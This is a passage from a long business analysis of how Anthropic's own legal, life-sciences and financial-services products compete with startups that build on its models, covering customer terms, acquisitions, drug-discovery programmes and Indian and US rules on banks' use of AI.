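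Harvey and Figma were exposed in different ways. Harvey does legal work with rented models, and Anthropic's legal plug-ins compete for that work, so better models help both companies. Figma built its business before these models existed, on a drawing tool that a whole team can use at once, but its investors have to worry that fewer people will need to draw.

### The Information's report

By June, Anthropic's customers were worried enough that The Information ran a long article headlined *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026), The Information counted 13 Anthropic tools for particular industries or kinds of work, released about once every five weeks. The first was Claude Code in February 2025, and the last were agents for financial services, Claude for Legal and Claude for Small Business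 in May 2026.

Amodei had justified Claude Code by the work that Anthropic's own staff do, but the staff also include lawyers who review contracts, designers who mock up screens, and accountants. Read generously, his rule would allow Anthropic to sell software for any job that a large technology company has a department for, which covers most office software. It would still exclude hospitals and haulage, at least for now.

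The Information also reported that Anthropic used to tell customers when it was about to launch a product that might compete with theirs, and doesn't always do so now. Customers are worse off without that notice, whatever the reason they don't get it. With three months' warning, a startup could finish a feature, sign its larger customers to longer contracts or start testing another company's model, but it could also tell Anthropic's rivals. A company that launches something every five weeks and has thousands of customers whose products might overlap with its own would find it hard to keep warning them, even if it wanted to.

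The third finding concerned Anthropic's new model, released that week. PYMNTS writes that Anthropic said it would degrade the model's performance when customers used it to develop their own AI software or hardware. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Customers whose requests are passed on get a worse answer instead of a refusal, which fits the word "degrade".

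How much this matters to a startup depends on what counts as developing AI. Read broadly, PYMNTS's wording would cover Harvey, Figma and nearly every other API customer, and Anthropic would be making its best model less useful to the customers it wants to sell it to. It more likely applies to people who train models or design chips. Even that narrower rule would affect application companies more each year, because Cursor, Genspark and Harvey all now train their own models to avoid their suppliers' prices. An engineer who wants help with the next version of Tenet might find Claude less useful for that than for any other task.

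Anthropic's customers gave The Information several reasons for thinking they would survive. Some said their products fit the way an industry operates or meet its requirements for monitoring what the software does. Others pointed out that they offer models from several companies, which Anthropic won't do.

Matt Rogers, who worked on the first iPhone and co-founded Nest, describes a precedent in *I worked with Steve Jobs at Apple* (Rogers, 2026). Apple's updates wiped out products by copying their features. Tile's tracking tags lost out to AirTags, which worked with parts of the iPhone that Tile couldn't reach. The password manager 1Password survived by moving from individuals to large organisations, where it manages access for a whole workforce. Rogers invests in young companies and wants to encourage founders, but in his examples the survivors did move to customers who needed more than a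 free feature.

He also claims that the AI labs can't realistically redesign the work of every hospital, insurer and law firm. That is true, but they have started to do it for the largest by sending engineers to work inside big customers, as Harvey does with its own "legal engineering" teams.

### What a supplier could learn

Those engineers are one source of a fear that goes beyond copied features. An engineer who spends six months connecting Claude to a bank's systems learns how the bank approves loans, which steps annoy its staff, and what it pays for its current software. She then returns to a company that makes software for banks. Semafor writes that to a suspicious observer this customer support "looks a lot like reconnaissance".

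The other source is the data, because every request Harvey sends to a model includes its instructions. Someone who could read enough of these requests would see how Harvey breaks up the work of checking 900 contracts and which prompts it had to rewrite. Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, told Semafor that companies need the labs' products to stay competitive, but that using them means handing their intellectual property to "somebody who might be trying to replace you". He added that he personally wasn't scared of Anthropic.

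Law firms have the same worry, though less directly. Semafor asks what would stop a lab that had taken in enough legal work from competing with them. In America, professional rules would prevent much of this, since most states don't let companies owned by non-lawyers practise law. But the rules wouldn't stop a company's legal department from using Claude to review agreements it used to send to a law firm.

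Anthropic's Mohiuddin defended the company's record on Cursor but said he thought such distrust was fair because Anthropic is "both a frontier lab that's building models and a product company that has applications".

Harvey uses the fear to sell its product. Harvey (2026) announced its latest funding as a way to help legal teams "own their intelligence", and the company plans to build separate models for individual clients, so that what one firm's model learns stays with that firm. A law firm that accepts the offer still has to trust Harvey with the same documents, and Harvey also has engineers working inside its customers' firms. Unlike Anthropic, though, Harvey has no other business that could profit from betraying its customers.

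### What the terms and the prospectus cover

The labs say they won't use customers' data in this way, and Semafor points readers to their terms for business customers. In 2025, those terms barred Anthropic from training its models on customers' content and required OpenAI to get a customer's agreement before using their content to improve its services. This is the most important promise for a law firm, because a client's secrets shouldn't then appear in answers to other users.

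The promise covers what customers send, but not everything a supplier can learn from having them as customers. Anthropic can see from its invoices that legal companies are buying five times as many tokens as last year, without opening a single contract. A ban on training also doesn't remove what an engineer remembers. A bank can write a stricter agreement for the engineers it lets in, and a large one presumably will, but a startup in JP Nagar takes the standard terms.

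A promise about data does not prevent the supplier from entering its customers' market, and in Bangalore Amodei refused to promise that Anthropic would stay out. Anthropic's 2025 terms did, however, bar customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model, and OpenAI's barred them from using its models' answers to develop competing models. Read literally, Anthropic's clause covers more kinds of products each time the company launches something. A legal startup that did not compete with any Anthropic product in January 2026 was competing with Claude for Legal by June, without having changed its own product.

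Anthropic filed its share prospectus in October 2026 and amended it on 2 November to add accounts for the first nine months of the year. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 per cent of its $33.2 billion revenue in that period, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. The estimate covers violations of every kind, so it doesn't show how many of these customers were building competitors, but it suggests that Anthropic does not fully enforce its written rules against paying customers.

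The amended prospectus also shows that Anthropic depends little on any one application company. No customer brought in more than 10 per cent of revenue, though the top five together accounted for about a quarter. Even if Harvey passed all its revenue to Anthropic, that would be about half of one per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue. Customers who pay by use matter much more as a group, bringing in 79 per cent of revenue, while subscriptions brought in the rest. That 79 per cent includes companies that use Claude for their own work as well as those that resell it.

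Investors reading the filing seem to have focused on other issues. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) closely reads the original October text and draws lessons mainly about safety, control of the company, cash and computing power. He sees AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan, which Anthropic describes in the filing as necessary to keep up with rivals. If he is right, taking over legal software is a sideline for Anthropic. But a sideline for a company with $80 billion of annualised revenue can still be larger than Harvey's whole market, so this may not reassure Harvey.

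### Why model makers still need partners

Close competition between model makers limits how badly each can treat its customers. Suppose legal software companies spend $500 million a year on Claude, and Anthropic could earn $100 million a year from a legal product of its own. If the launch leads those companies to move half of their spending to OpenAI, Anthropic loses $250 million a year to gain $100 million. If they had no good alternative to Claude, they would keep paying, and Anthropic would earn the extra $100 million without losing any of the $500 million.

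Spellbook carried out this threat when it moved to OpenAI. OpenAI courted Harvey and Legora by launching its legal product as something for them to build on, perhaps because it knew they could take their business to Anthropic. Companies that can switch are also safer from interruptions. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, following a government order, a law firm using Harvey could carry on with another company's model.

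But the argument holds only if at least one good model maker stays out of the customer's market, and in law that stopped being true in September. If Spellbook leaves Anthropic for competing with it, it has to buy from OpenAI, which also competes with it. If all the model makers enter a field at about the same time, none of them loses much, because each gains customers who left the others.

Harvey can partly escape this with open-weight models. American companies such as Fireworks AI offer to run Kimi K3 on servers in the United States without keeping the data. Harvey can't yet do its hardest work with these models, and its customers also expect the newest Claude and GPT. But both suppliers know that Harvey can move its routine work to Tenet if either one raises prices or moves too far into the legal market.

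## Biology: Anthropic enters a field it had called inefficient

Biology was the first example Amodei gave Kamath of a field that Anthropic would leave to others, and he never mentioned law. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he thought it would be "really inefficient" for the company to "do all that work" because few of its staff are biologists.

An AI researcher at Anthropic creates more value by improving Claude than by learning cell biology, so the company does better to sell tokens to biologists. But a newly hired biologist doesn't give up AI research to do biology. Once enough biologists have joined, the company needs another reason to stay out of the field, such as a shortage of computing power. Amodei didn't offer one, and biologists had already started joining Anthropic.

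### What Anthropic was doing by February

Eric Kauderer-Abrams left a diagnostics startup in mid-2025 to run Anthropic's life sciences team, which barely existed. In October the company released Claude for Life Sciences, which connected Claude to common laboratory software. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Anthropic said it would help researchers at each step of finding a drug, from reading studies to preparing documents for regulators. Early in February 2026, Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) described two leading research organisations using agents built on Claude for analysis and coordination.

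Anthropic also released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, shortly before Amodei's trip to Bangalore. Kauderer-Abrams later described it as the first Claude with extensive training in biology, according to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026).

A founder could still have reconciled all this with what Amodei told Kamath by assuming that Anthropic would make the tools and leave the discoveries to its customers. In January, Kauderer-Abrams had even warned drug companies not to "let Claude run open-loop", with no scientist supervising it.

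Near the end of the interview, Kamath asked Amodei to pick an industry he wasn't involved in, and Amodei forecast a biotech "renaissance". He said his instinct was that "we're about to cure a lot of diseases". He liked peptides, short chains of amino acids, because a designer can swap one amino acid at a time and keep improving the drug. With an ordinary small-molecule drug, improving one property often worsens another. He also mentioned CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take a patient's immune cells, re-engineer them to attack a cancer and put them back.

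Amodei wouldn't say whether big drug companies or small biotechs were the better bet. A founder most needs that answer, because a boom in cures could enrich Novartis or Anthropic and leave the startups no better off. Investors were putting money into the field. BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch* reports that in the weeks after the interview, Earendil Labs raised $787 million, with backing from Sanofi and Pfizer, and Eli Lilly agreed to pay up to $2.75 billion to expand its work with Insilico Medicine.

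### Buying the expertise

Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, the company named in BioSpace's headline, less than six weeks after the interview came out. Coefficient's main investor, the venture firm Dimension, told its own backers in a letter that the price was more than $400 million in stock, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly acquires medical AI startup Coefficient Bio for $400M+* (2026). Coefficient was about eight months old. It had built software to draft drug research plans, manage regulatory strategy and find new drug candidates, but it had never launched publicly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup*.

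Several of Coefficient Bio's eight people had worked on AI at the drug company Genentech, and pharmaphorum's *AI giant Anthropic buys Coefficient Bio for $400m* concludes that Anthropic was buying the talent. Anthropic paid about $50 million per person for expertise that would take a startup years to assemble, but it gave up only roughly 0.1 per cent of a company then worth $380 billion. By May investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and the same purchase would have cost it about 0.04 per cent.

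Anthropic also reportedly hired John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. By May, Anthropic had opened wet labs, where scientists do physical experiments. Kauderer-Abrams discussed this work at a biotechnology conference that month, though Reuters' September headline was *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026).

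Coefficient's owners did very well from the deal. Dimension held about half the company, so its share was worth about $200 million. Amodei advised Kamath on how a business can keep a supplier from taking its revenue. He didn't mention that the supplier might pay a lot for a company with no known revenue, though few founders can plan on that.

### What Claude Science does

Anthropic launched Claude Science on 30 June 2026. Suppose a scientist at a small biotech wants a drug that acts only in the kidney. She needs a target (a molecule for the drug to act on) that sits on the surface of kidney cells and almost nowhere else. In the past she might have searched a dozen databases, each with its own format, then written code to combine the results.

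With Claude Science, a researcher types a question in plain language. A coordinating agent divides the work and sends specialist agents to search the scientific literature and more than 60 databases of genes, proteins and chemicals. If the answer needs heavy computing, such as predicting how two proteins fit together, the agent drafts a plan, asks her before it uses a new machine, submits the job to her lab's computers and collects the results. Another agent then checks for false citations, numbers with no source and charts that don't match their code. She gets a ranked list of targets, along with the code and a record of each step, so a colleague can repeat the analysis months later.

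Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes results from early users. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, used it to build a system that writes long literature reviews. One review used to take his team up to two years. He now has about ten, though the team is still working with experts to improve the agents that check the reviews. An epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, completed genetic analyses of brain tumours in about a tenth of the usual time, and his group checked the results independently. Anthropic chose these examples to sell the product, so they are probably among its best.

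Many startups sell some part of this. Anthropic's sales page, *Claude for Life Science Teams*, quotes a company that makes an agent to automate bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. The company chose Claude after testing half a dozen model providers. Claude Science now automates much of the same analysis, and anyone with a paid Claude plan can use it. Startups that sell literature-search tools or interfaces to public protein databases face the same competition. Building such products may take real biological knowledge, which should have been a moat by Amodei's account, but Anthropic could also write the software once it had people with that knowledge.

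The page also quotes Axiom, which builds AI to predict whether a drug will be toxic. Axiom could be safer than the bioinformatics company if its predictions rest on measurements nobody else has, rather than on public data that Claude Science can also read.

Changing supplier wouldn't help these startups much, as the legal software companies also found. OpenAI has built GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological reasoning, and *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* (Buntz, 2026) lists Amgen and Moderna among the model's early users. So for companies that sell software to biologists, Amodei's reassurance lasted about four months. Anthropic's claims for Claude grew just as quickly. At the launch, Zubair Jandali, who heads the company's sales to healthcare and life sciences companies, recalled the January claim that Claude could help with research and said that now "Claude can run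 the work".

### Anthropic's own drugs

On the same day, Anthropic said it would look for drugs itself. Read narrowly, Amodei's words to Kamath could be consistent with Claude Science, since biologists using the tool still make the discoveries. But running an in-house drug programme is very close to doing "all that work".

Anthropic gave two main reasons for starting its own drug discovery programs. It would start with neglected diseases, which drug companies consider unprofitable, and work on the early stages before human trials. The work would also teach it how to build better models and tools for the rest of the industry, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) includes a later version of the second reason, that the best way to find the bottlenecks is to "get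 deeply involved in real drug programs".

This is nearly the reason Amodei gave for Claude Code, except that Anthropic's staff already wrote code. They lacked that experience in biology, and the company set out to acquire it. If Anthropic is willing to do that, a founder in any field can infer very little from the company's inexperience about whether it will stay away.

Buntz thinks Anthropic has a more commercial motive, which is to look like a drug developer to the drug companies it wants as customers. He notes that Kauderer-Abrams didn't say what Anthropic would do with a promising drug if it found one. That choice would determine whether Anthropic supplies biotech companies by licensing its discoveries to them or competes with them by running its own trials and selling the medicine.

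Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), published in late October, describes programmes for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy and research partnerships with six organisations. The muscular dystrophy work came with the acquisition of another company, Mithril Medicine, a biotech run by one man, Cody Tranbarger. He had used Claude to manage contracts, shipments and experiments at 11 outside laboratories, and in under 18 months he took a treatment from an idea to tests in mice, with encouraging first results. Tranbarger now works at Anthropic. Human trials could begin at the end of 2028 at the earliest, according to 龙's *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*.

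So no biotech will lose a sale to an Anthropic medicine for years. The limit to neglected diseases is less reassuring than the timetable, because treating a rare disease can still be profitable. Drug companies can charge a lot for the only treatment for a disease, and many small biotechs exist to develop one. Anthropic also doesn't describe biology to its shareholders as charity. Its prospectus argues that AI could "profoundly accelerate the rate of progress in biology and medicine", and CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* treats this as part of the company's plan to keep growing after its share sale.

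### How the industry reacted

The large drug companies have mostly reacted as customers. In September Novo Nordisk, which makes Ozempic, said it would use Claude Science as part of an effort to become "the world's most AI-driven healthcare company" (Jensen, 2026, *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*). Bristol Myers Squibb joined Anthropic's research partners and uses Claude to plan early trials and estimate their chance of success. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* says it is far too early to tell whether Anthropic will compete with such companies.

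Their executives were more restrained about the science. Chris Boerner, who runs Bristol Myers Squibb, warned at the June launch against getting "over our skis" with talk of curing cancer, though his company screens all its small-molecule candidates with AI before they reach a laboratory. Lotte Bjerre Knudsen, who led much of the research behind Ozempic, expected AI to reduce failures, but said people would have to keep listening to Derek Lowe, a chemist and well-known sceptic about AI in drug discovery, "probably for another 10 years".

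Lowe objects that engineers understand computer chips because they designed them, whereas the human body evolved and nobody has plans for it. Amodei, who was on stage with Knudsen, basically agreed that biology is messy. He thinks AI can make sense of that complexity in a way earlier technology couldn't, though he admitted he couldn't be confident of it.

Founder Marc Tessier-Lavigne of Xaira Therapeutics was optimistic about AI-designed drugs but didn't expect anyone to get one by pushing a button soon. Ellis-Taitt (2026), in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*, is less confident in companies like his, and argues that specialist AI firms have only a short time to show they offer something the labs can't build or buy. Large drug companies can act on Anthropic's early results without waiting for a clinical trial, because faster document review saves money immediately.

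### What software can't speed up much

Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, divides the time it takes to develop a drug into finding information, organising the work, and waiting for biological experiments in cells, animals and people. In MedCity News' *Anthropic Launches Claude Science to Court Pharma Ahead of IPO*, he says AI can reduce the first almost to zero and cut the second, but "the biological latency we're stuck with". He estimates that this wait makes up about 60 per cent of the total.

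A drug now takes about 12 years to develop, so the biological part is a little over seven. Narasimhan, who sits on Anthropic's board and has reason to be hopeful, thinks AI could bring the total down to seven or eight years, which is still most of the current 12. Even eight would require the other delays to shrink from almost five years to less than one, which is a lot to expect of any large organisation.

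AI drug startups have to spend their money on developing drugs. Superluminal Medicines, for example, raised $60 million in September 2026, after Anthropic had announced its own programme, to develop a drug for rare forms of obesity. *An AI drug specialist zeroes in on rare forms of obesity* (Wu, 2026) reports that the drug should work like Imcivree, which Rhythm Pharmaceuticals already sells, but perhaps more selectively.

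| Stage | What software can do | What Superluminal still has to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Search the papers and genetic data in hours | Little, since Imcivree already works this way in patients |
| Designing the drug | Propose and rank thousands of molecules | Making the best ones and testing them in cells |
| Checking safety | Predict some of the problems | Animal studies |
| Human trials | Plan the trial and draft the paperwork | Finding, treating and following patients with a rare condition |
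| Approval | Assemble and check the application | Meeting the regulator's demands, including new studies |
| Patents | Search earlier patents and help with drafting | Filing in many countries and defending the patent in court |

A competitor with Claude Science could reproduce most of the work in the middle column, but it would have to do the work in the right-hand column from the beginning, because a regulator won't approve its molecule based on trials of Superluminal's. If Superluminal is three years ahead when human trials begin, it will probably still be about three years ahead at the end. By contrast, Genspark's lead in slides lasted months, and Kuse's leads were even shorter.

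Superluminal's data also come mostly from the right-hand column. Each molecule it makes and rejects gives it a measurement that should help it design the next molecule. Unless the company publishes these measurements, they aren't in any public database, and Claude can't find them by searching.

The patent usually lasts 20 years from filing and can cover the molecule, but it is a limited defence because other companies may develop a different molecule that acts on the same target. Superluminal is trying to do roughly this to Rhythm. Software makes such alternatives easier to find. 龙 reports that Claude, with little supervision, produced about 35,000 antibody designs in a month for Divergence Labs, an Anthropic partner working on food allergies. Early laboratory screening found 23 promising designs.

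Faster development would also make a patent more valuable. If a company files in the third year of a 12-year project, it has 11 years left as the drug's only seller. If the project takes eight years, the company has 15.

Software is already taking over regulatory paperwork. Enveda, another partner, had Claude review 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents. Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and seven more, and cut the time people spent on the review from over 25 hours to under three. It also drafted a regulatory document in four hours, work that normally takes about three months. Startups that sell such drafting should worry, but a company seeking approval for a drug benefits because it spends less on paperwork and the regulator still requires the trial.

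A startup that is protected from competition with Anthropic can still fail because most drug candidates do. Narasimhan says about 8 per cent of candidates succeed and that AI might raise this to 16 per cent. Even then, a startup with one drug would fail about five times in six.

### Companies with their own laboratory data

Manifold Bio designs medicines that travel to a particular organ. It can release millions of candidate molecules into a living body at once and measure where they end up. Manifold used Claude Science to choose the targets for its latest experiments, and Claude ranked them by criteria the company had learned from its own unpublished results. Another company that asked Claude the same question could get a worse list because it wouldn't have those results.

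A better Claude mostly helps a company like Manifold, because it makes each experiment easier to plan and the results easier to use. Amodei's advice to build on the API where you can do something Anthropic can't has held up best here. But Manifold is protected by its experiments, not by Anthropic's lack of biologists, which Amodei had pointed to and Anthropic has since fixed.

Xaira is collecting data on a larger scale. It switches off single genes in cells, or treats the cells with chemicals, and measures what changes. A model trained on enough of these experiments can begin to predict the effect of changing two or three genes together, even in a type of cell that was not in its training data. In the spring of 2026 Xaira published work covering 16 cellular settings, and it is moving on to tissues that matter more for treatment. Tessier-Lavigne hopes such models will help match drugs to patients.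 He says two-thirds of failures in clinical trials happen because researchers can't identify the people who would respond.

Anthropic can use data of this kind to train its models. It is easy to train a model on code because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. In biology, Kauderer-Abrams said, there is often "no single unambiguous source of truth" to train on. Experiments can supply some of the missing answers, which is a good reason for an AI company to open a laboratory. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic reports that Claude can already design proteins that stick to a chosen target as well as leading human experts, or better. Its biology lab has also published discoveries, including an unusual pattern of DNA in viruses. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) covers the dispute over the DNA pattern.

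A company can get such data without owning a laboratory. Tranbarger ran Mithril's experiments through other people's laboratories, and Anthropic could do the same on a much larger budget. Laboratory data is therefore a moat only while a competitor would need a long time to produce something equivalent. Ten years of results from living animals protect a company much better than measurements a contract laboratory could repeat in a month, because Anthropic can pay for more animals but can't make each experiment finish sooner.

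Partnerships may let Anthropic learn from other companies' experiments without repeating them. BigHat Biosciences, which has an automated laboratory, tested about 1,010 versions of its molecules in ten weeks. Partway through, Claude and the researchers reviewed the raw data and changed the measurements and the plan. One molecule eventually bound its target more than ten times as strongly, according to 龙. BigHat got better molecules and kept its laboratory, while Anthropic's scientists saw which changes to the plan worked. They can use that lesson in Anthropic's own drug programme even if BigHat's data never enters a training run.

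Biology startups also need Anthropic's permission to make full use of its strongest models. A model that can design a medicine can also help someone design a poison, so Anthropic restricts what these models will do in biology. Organisations it trusts can get looser limits through a verification programme. The restriction is sensible, but it means that a company that now develops drugs decides which other drug developers get that permission. Bristol Myers Squibb will probably be approved easily, but two founders in JP Nagar with a rented bench and no published work may have to wait or use a weaker model.

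## Financial services: regulation as protection

The most important permission in finance is a government licence, which a company needs to take deposits, trade shares for customers or give investment advice. Licensed companies must also follow detailed rules. Amodei thought it made no sense for Anthropic to learn all these rules. Yet earlier in the interview, when Kamath mentioned researching the stock market with Claude Code, Amodei replied, "We even have an optimized Claude for financial services," according to The Singju Post. Anthropic had released that product in 2025.

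The two remarks are compatible because they concern different jobs. A company can sell a bank a tool that reads loan applications without becoming a lender, just as a spreadsheet maker doesn't need a banking licence. The bank decides whether to lend and answers to the regulator for bad decisions. Amodei was declining to do the bank's job, while Anthropic was already selling the tool. This offers founders only limited comfort, because most startups that build on Claude for banks are also selling a tool.

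### Who answers for a mistake in India

Kamath's own company, Zerodha, is a stockbroker regulated by the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI). Suppose Zerodha used Claude to answer customers' questions, and Claude told a customer that a trade needed less collateral than it did. The customer would then lose money when Zerodha closed the trade.

Zerodha couldn't blame Anthropic for an AI tool's failures, because Regulation 16C, which SEBI added in February 2025, makes a regulated firm that uses AI "solely responsible" for the security of investors' data, the output it relies on and its compliance with the law. ABCAUS's *SEBI fixes responsibility for use of artificial intelligence and machine learning tools* reproduces the wording, which applies whether the firm built or bought the tool, and however little the firm uses it. A large broker might negotiate some compensation from its supplier,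 but that would be a private matter between the two companies.

The firm must also disclose its AI. In 2019, SEBI ordered brokers to report the AI systems they offer and use. The National Stock Exchange was still enforcing this in April 2026, with a deadline and penalties, according to Chartered Secretary (2026). Research analysts must tell clients whether and how much they use AI, according to TaxGuru.

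Regulation 16C puts no duty on the supplier, but a broker that will take all the blame has good reason to ask its supplier hard questions.

The Reserve Bank of India, which supervises banks, has been more explicit about those questions. Its governor, Sanjay Malhotra, told bankers in August 2026 that the bank, not the algorithm, is ultimately accountable for a decision (राज, *RBI Governor on AI Adoption*, 2026). A draft published in June would require banks to be able to shut down any AI model immediately if it produced harmful or wrong results, according to Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). On 3 December the Reserve Bank issued guidance that calls for independent validation of models from outside providers (EconoTimes, *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*, 2026). In independent validation, someone with no stake in the model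 checks whether it works for the bank's purpose and where it fails.

### What an American bank has to know about its software

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on validating models with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines a "model" as any complex statistical method that turns data into an estimate, such as a credit score. Under the guidance, a bank that buys a model should understand its design, its performance and the data behind it. Someone should validate the model, normally before the bank first uses it, and the bank should keep comparing the model's estimates with what happens. The regulators accept that a supplier may keep its code secret, but the bank is still responsible for the model.

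This is probably a weaker moat than it looks, even for a startup that can produce all the evidence. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance doesn't cover a product built on Claude. The regulators also can't enforce the guidance directly. They won't criticise a bank just for ignoring it, although they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

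One of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks. On 4 November it filled part of the gap with a framework for examining their use of generative AI and agents. The OCC (2026) tells its examiners to focus more on what could go wrong and how much a person oversees than on how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that this framework creates no enforceable requirements either, but a bank that uses AI has the same legal duties as one that doesn't.

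More regulation may follow. The agencies plan to formally ask banks about their use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), though The Financial Express notes that such a request imposes no new rules.

Tolomia (2026) reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus of every routine* that by mid-2026, examiners were asking about suppliers, kill switches and control of AI in every routine examination, without waiting for binding rules. A bank that expects these questions will pass them on to its suppliers. A startup then has to vouch for its own software and for a rented model that it can't inspect, and it has to repeat its tests every time it moves to a newer Claude. Anthropic made both its finance tools and the model underneath, so it can answer more of the questions itself.

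| | SEBI's rules for securities firms | US guidance for banks |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the licence | The broker, adviser or analyst | The bank |
| Who keeps records | The firm, which also reports its AI systems | The bank; a list of its models is common practice |
| Who is liable | The firm alone, even for a tool it bought | The bank, under the laws that already apply to it |
| What the supplier must prove | Whatever the firm demands | Enough for the bank to judge the product and monitor it |

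### Opening one account

The licence covers only part of the work. Suppose a cloth exporter in Surat wants an account at an Indian bank. A holding company in Mauritius owns half of the exporter, and Meera Shah owns 60 per cent of the holding company, which gives her an indirect share of 30 per cent. Before opening the account, the bank must find out who the real owners are and whether any of them is under sanctions or likely to be laundering money. Banks call this "know your customer", or KYC.

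| Step | What a general model can do | What else the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gather documents | Spot what is missing and draft a request | The client's private papers |
| Identify the owners | Read the share registers and work out Shah's 30 per cent | Company records, some of which cost money |
| Look for warnings | Compare names with sanctions lists and news reports | Commercial databases of companies and people |
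| Examine a match | Find that the Meera Shah on the list was born in 1951 and the client in 1983 | Someone to confirm it |
| Accept or refuse the client | Draft a recommendation | A licensed bank and an officer who answers for the decision |
| Keep the file and report suspicions | Organise the file and draft the report | The bank, which has the legal duty |

If the first four steps take an analyst five hours and the officer's decision takes half an hour, nearly all the time that software can save is in the first four steps. A KYC startup also earns its money from those steps. Anthropic can't make the decision or open the exporter's account without the bank's licence, but it could assemble the exporter's file without one, as the startup does.

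The work on a credit memo, which sets out the case for making a loan, divides in much the same way. A model can calculate the borrower's ratios, compare the borrower's accounts with last year's and write a draft. The bank has to supply the borrower's repayment history, and a credit officer has to approve the loan and explain the decision if the borrower defaults.

This division may shift. Morrison Foerster distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each action before it happens, from one "on the loop", who watches the system and can step in. One officer can watch many more decisions than she can approve. With officers on the loop, the bank would still be accountable for every decision, but it would need fewer officers and could hand more of the work to its software supplier.

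### The finance agents of May 2026

Anthropic released ten agent templates for finance on 5 May 2026, ten weeks after Kamath published the interview. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* divides them into two groups of five. The research agents build pitchbooks (the slides a bank uses to win a client), prepare bankers for meetings, read companies' results, maintain financial models and follow industries. The operations agents review valuations, reconcile ledgers, close the month's books, check financial statements and screen new clients.

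The KYC screener assembles the file, reviews the documents and prepares the difficult cases for the bank's compliance staff. In the Surat example, it would do most of the analyst's five hours of work and leave the decision to the officer. Anthropic tells users to approve the agents' work before it goes to a client or a regulator.

Anthropic kept to Amodei's words in a narrow sense, since it hasn't become a bank and each customer adapts the template to its own risk policies and approval process. But Amodei had said Anthropic stayed out of financial services because of the knowledge that compliance requires, and by May the company knew enough about one of the most heavily regulated tasks in banking to sell a first version of it.

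A template combines written instructions, connections to data, and extra Claude models that can take on smaller tasks for the main agent. Any paying customer can use one as a plug-in. A bank can also have Anthropic run the agent in its cloud, for instance on a nightly schedule, with a log of every decision and tool use. PYMNTS reported that some application companies count on monitoring features like these for protection. Anthropic now sells them too.

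The agents needed supervision. Anthropic recommended running them on Opus 4.7, which scored 64.37 per cent on a finance test by the evaluation company Vals AI, the best result of any model at the time. Later models probably do better, but a bank would still want a person to check the file because the bank would be liable for even a rare mistake.

Claude could already draw on data from suppliers such as FactSet, S&P Capital IQ, Morningstar and LSEG, the London Stock Exchange's data business. The launch added eight more connections, including Dun & Bradstreet for verifying that a business is what it claims to be and Verisk for insurance. Moody's built an app inside Claude with its credit ratings and records of more than 600 million companies, the kind of data needed for the third step in the Surat example. A bank must pay both Anthropic and Moody's to use the app.

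The customers Anthropic quotes include Carlyle, an investment firm that uses Claude for investing, operations and managing its portfolio, and Walleye Capital, a hedge fund that says all 400 of its staff use Claude Code. These testimonials show that large financial firms are willing to buy from Anthropic, but not how well the ten new agents work.

### Rogo and the unregulated part of banking

Rogo, a New York startup, sells AI to investment bankers for research and preparing client material. Before May, a bank that wanted an agent to draft pitchbooks could write its own instructions for Claude or buy a specialised product from a company like Rogo. Since then, it has also been able to start from Anthropic's template, and the other four research agents do work that such a company would hope to sell.

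Regulation doesn't protect Rogo much. Banks are heavily regulated, but a lot of bankers' daily work isn't, and putting together a table of comparable companies doesn't require a licence. In the OCC's terms, this is internal drafting, where a bank has the least reason to be strict about suppliers. A startup that screens clients for money laundering is closer to the regulated decision, but Anthropic sells a template for that too.

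Rogo's protection has to come from how established it is inside the bank. At the launch event, Amodei said software companies would need moats other than the difficulty of writing software (PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts SaaS Pivot as AI Coding Surges*). If Rogo's software draws on a bank's past deals and several hundred bankers use it every day, a replacement would have to connect to the same files, persuade the same people to switch and pass the bank's checks on new suppliers. But if the bank's programmers already use Claude Code, Anthropic has passed some of those checks too.

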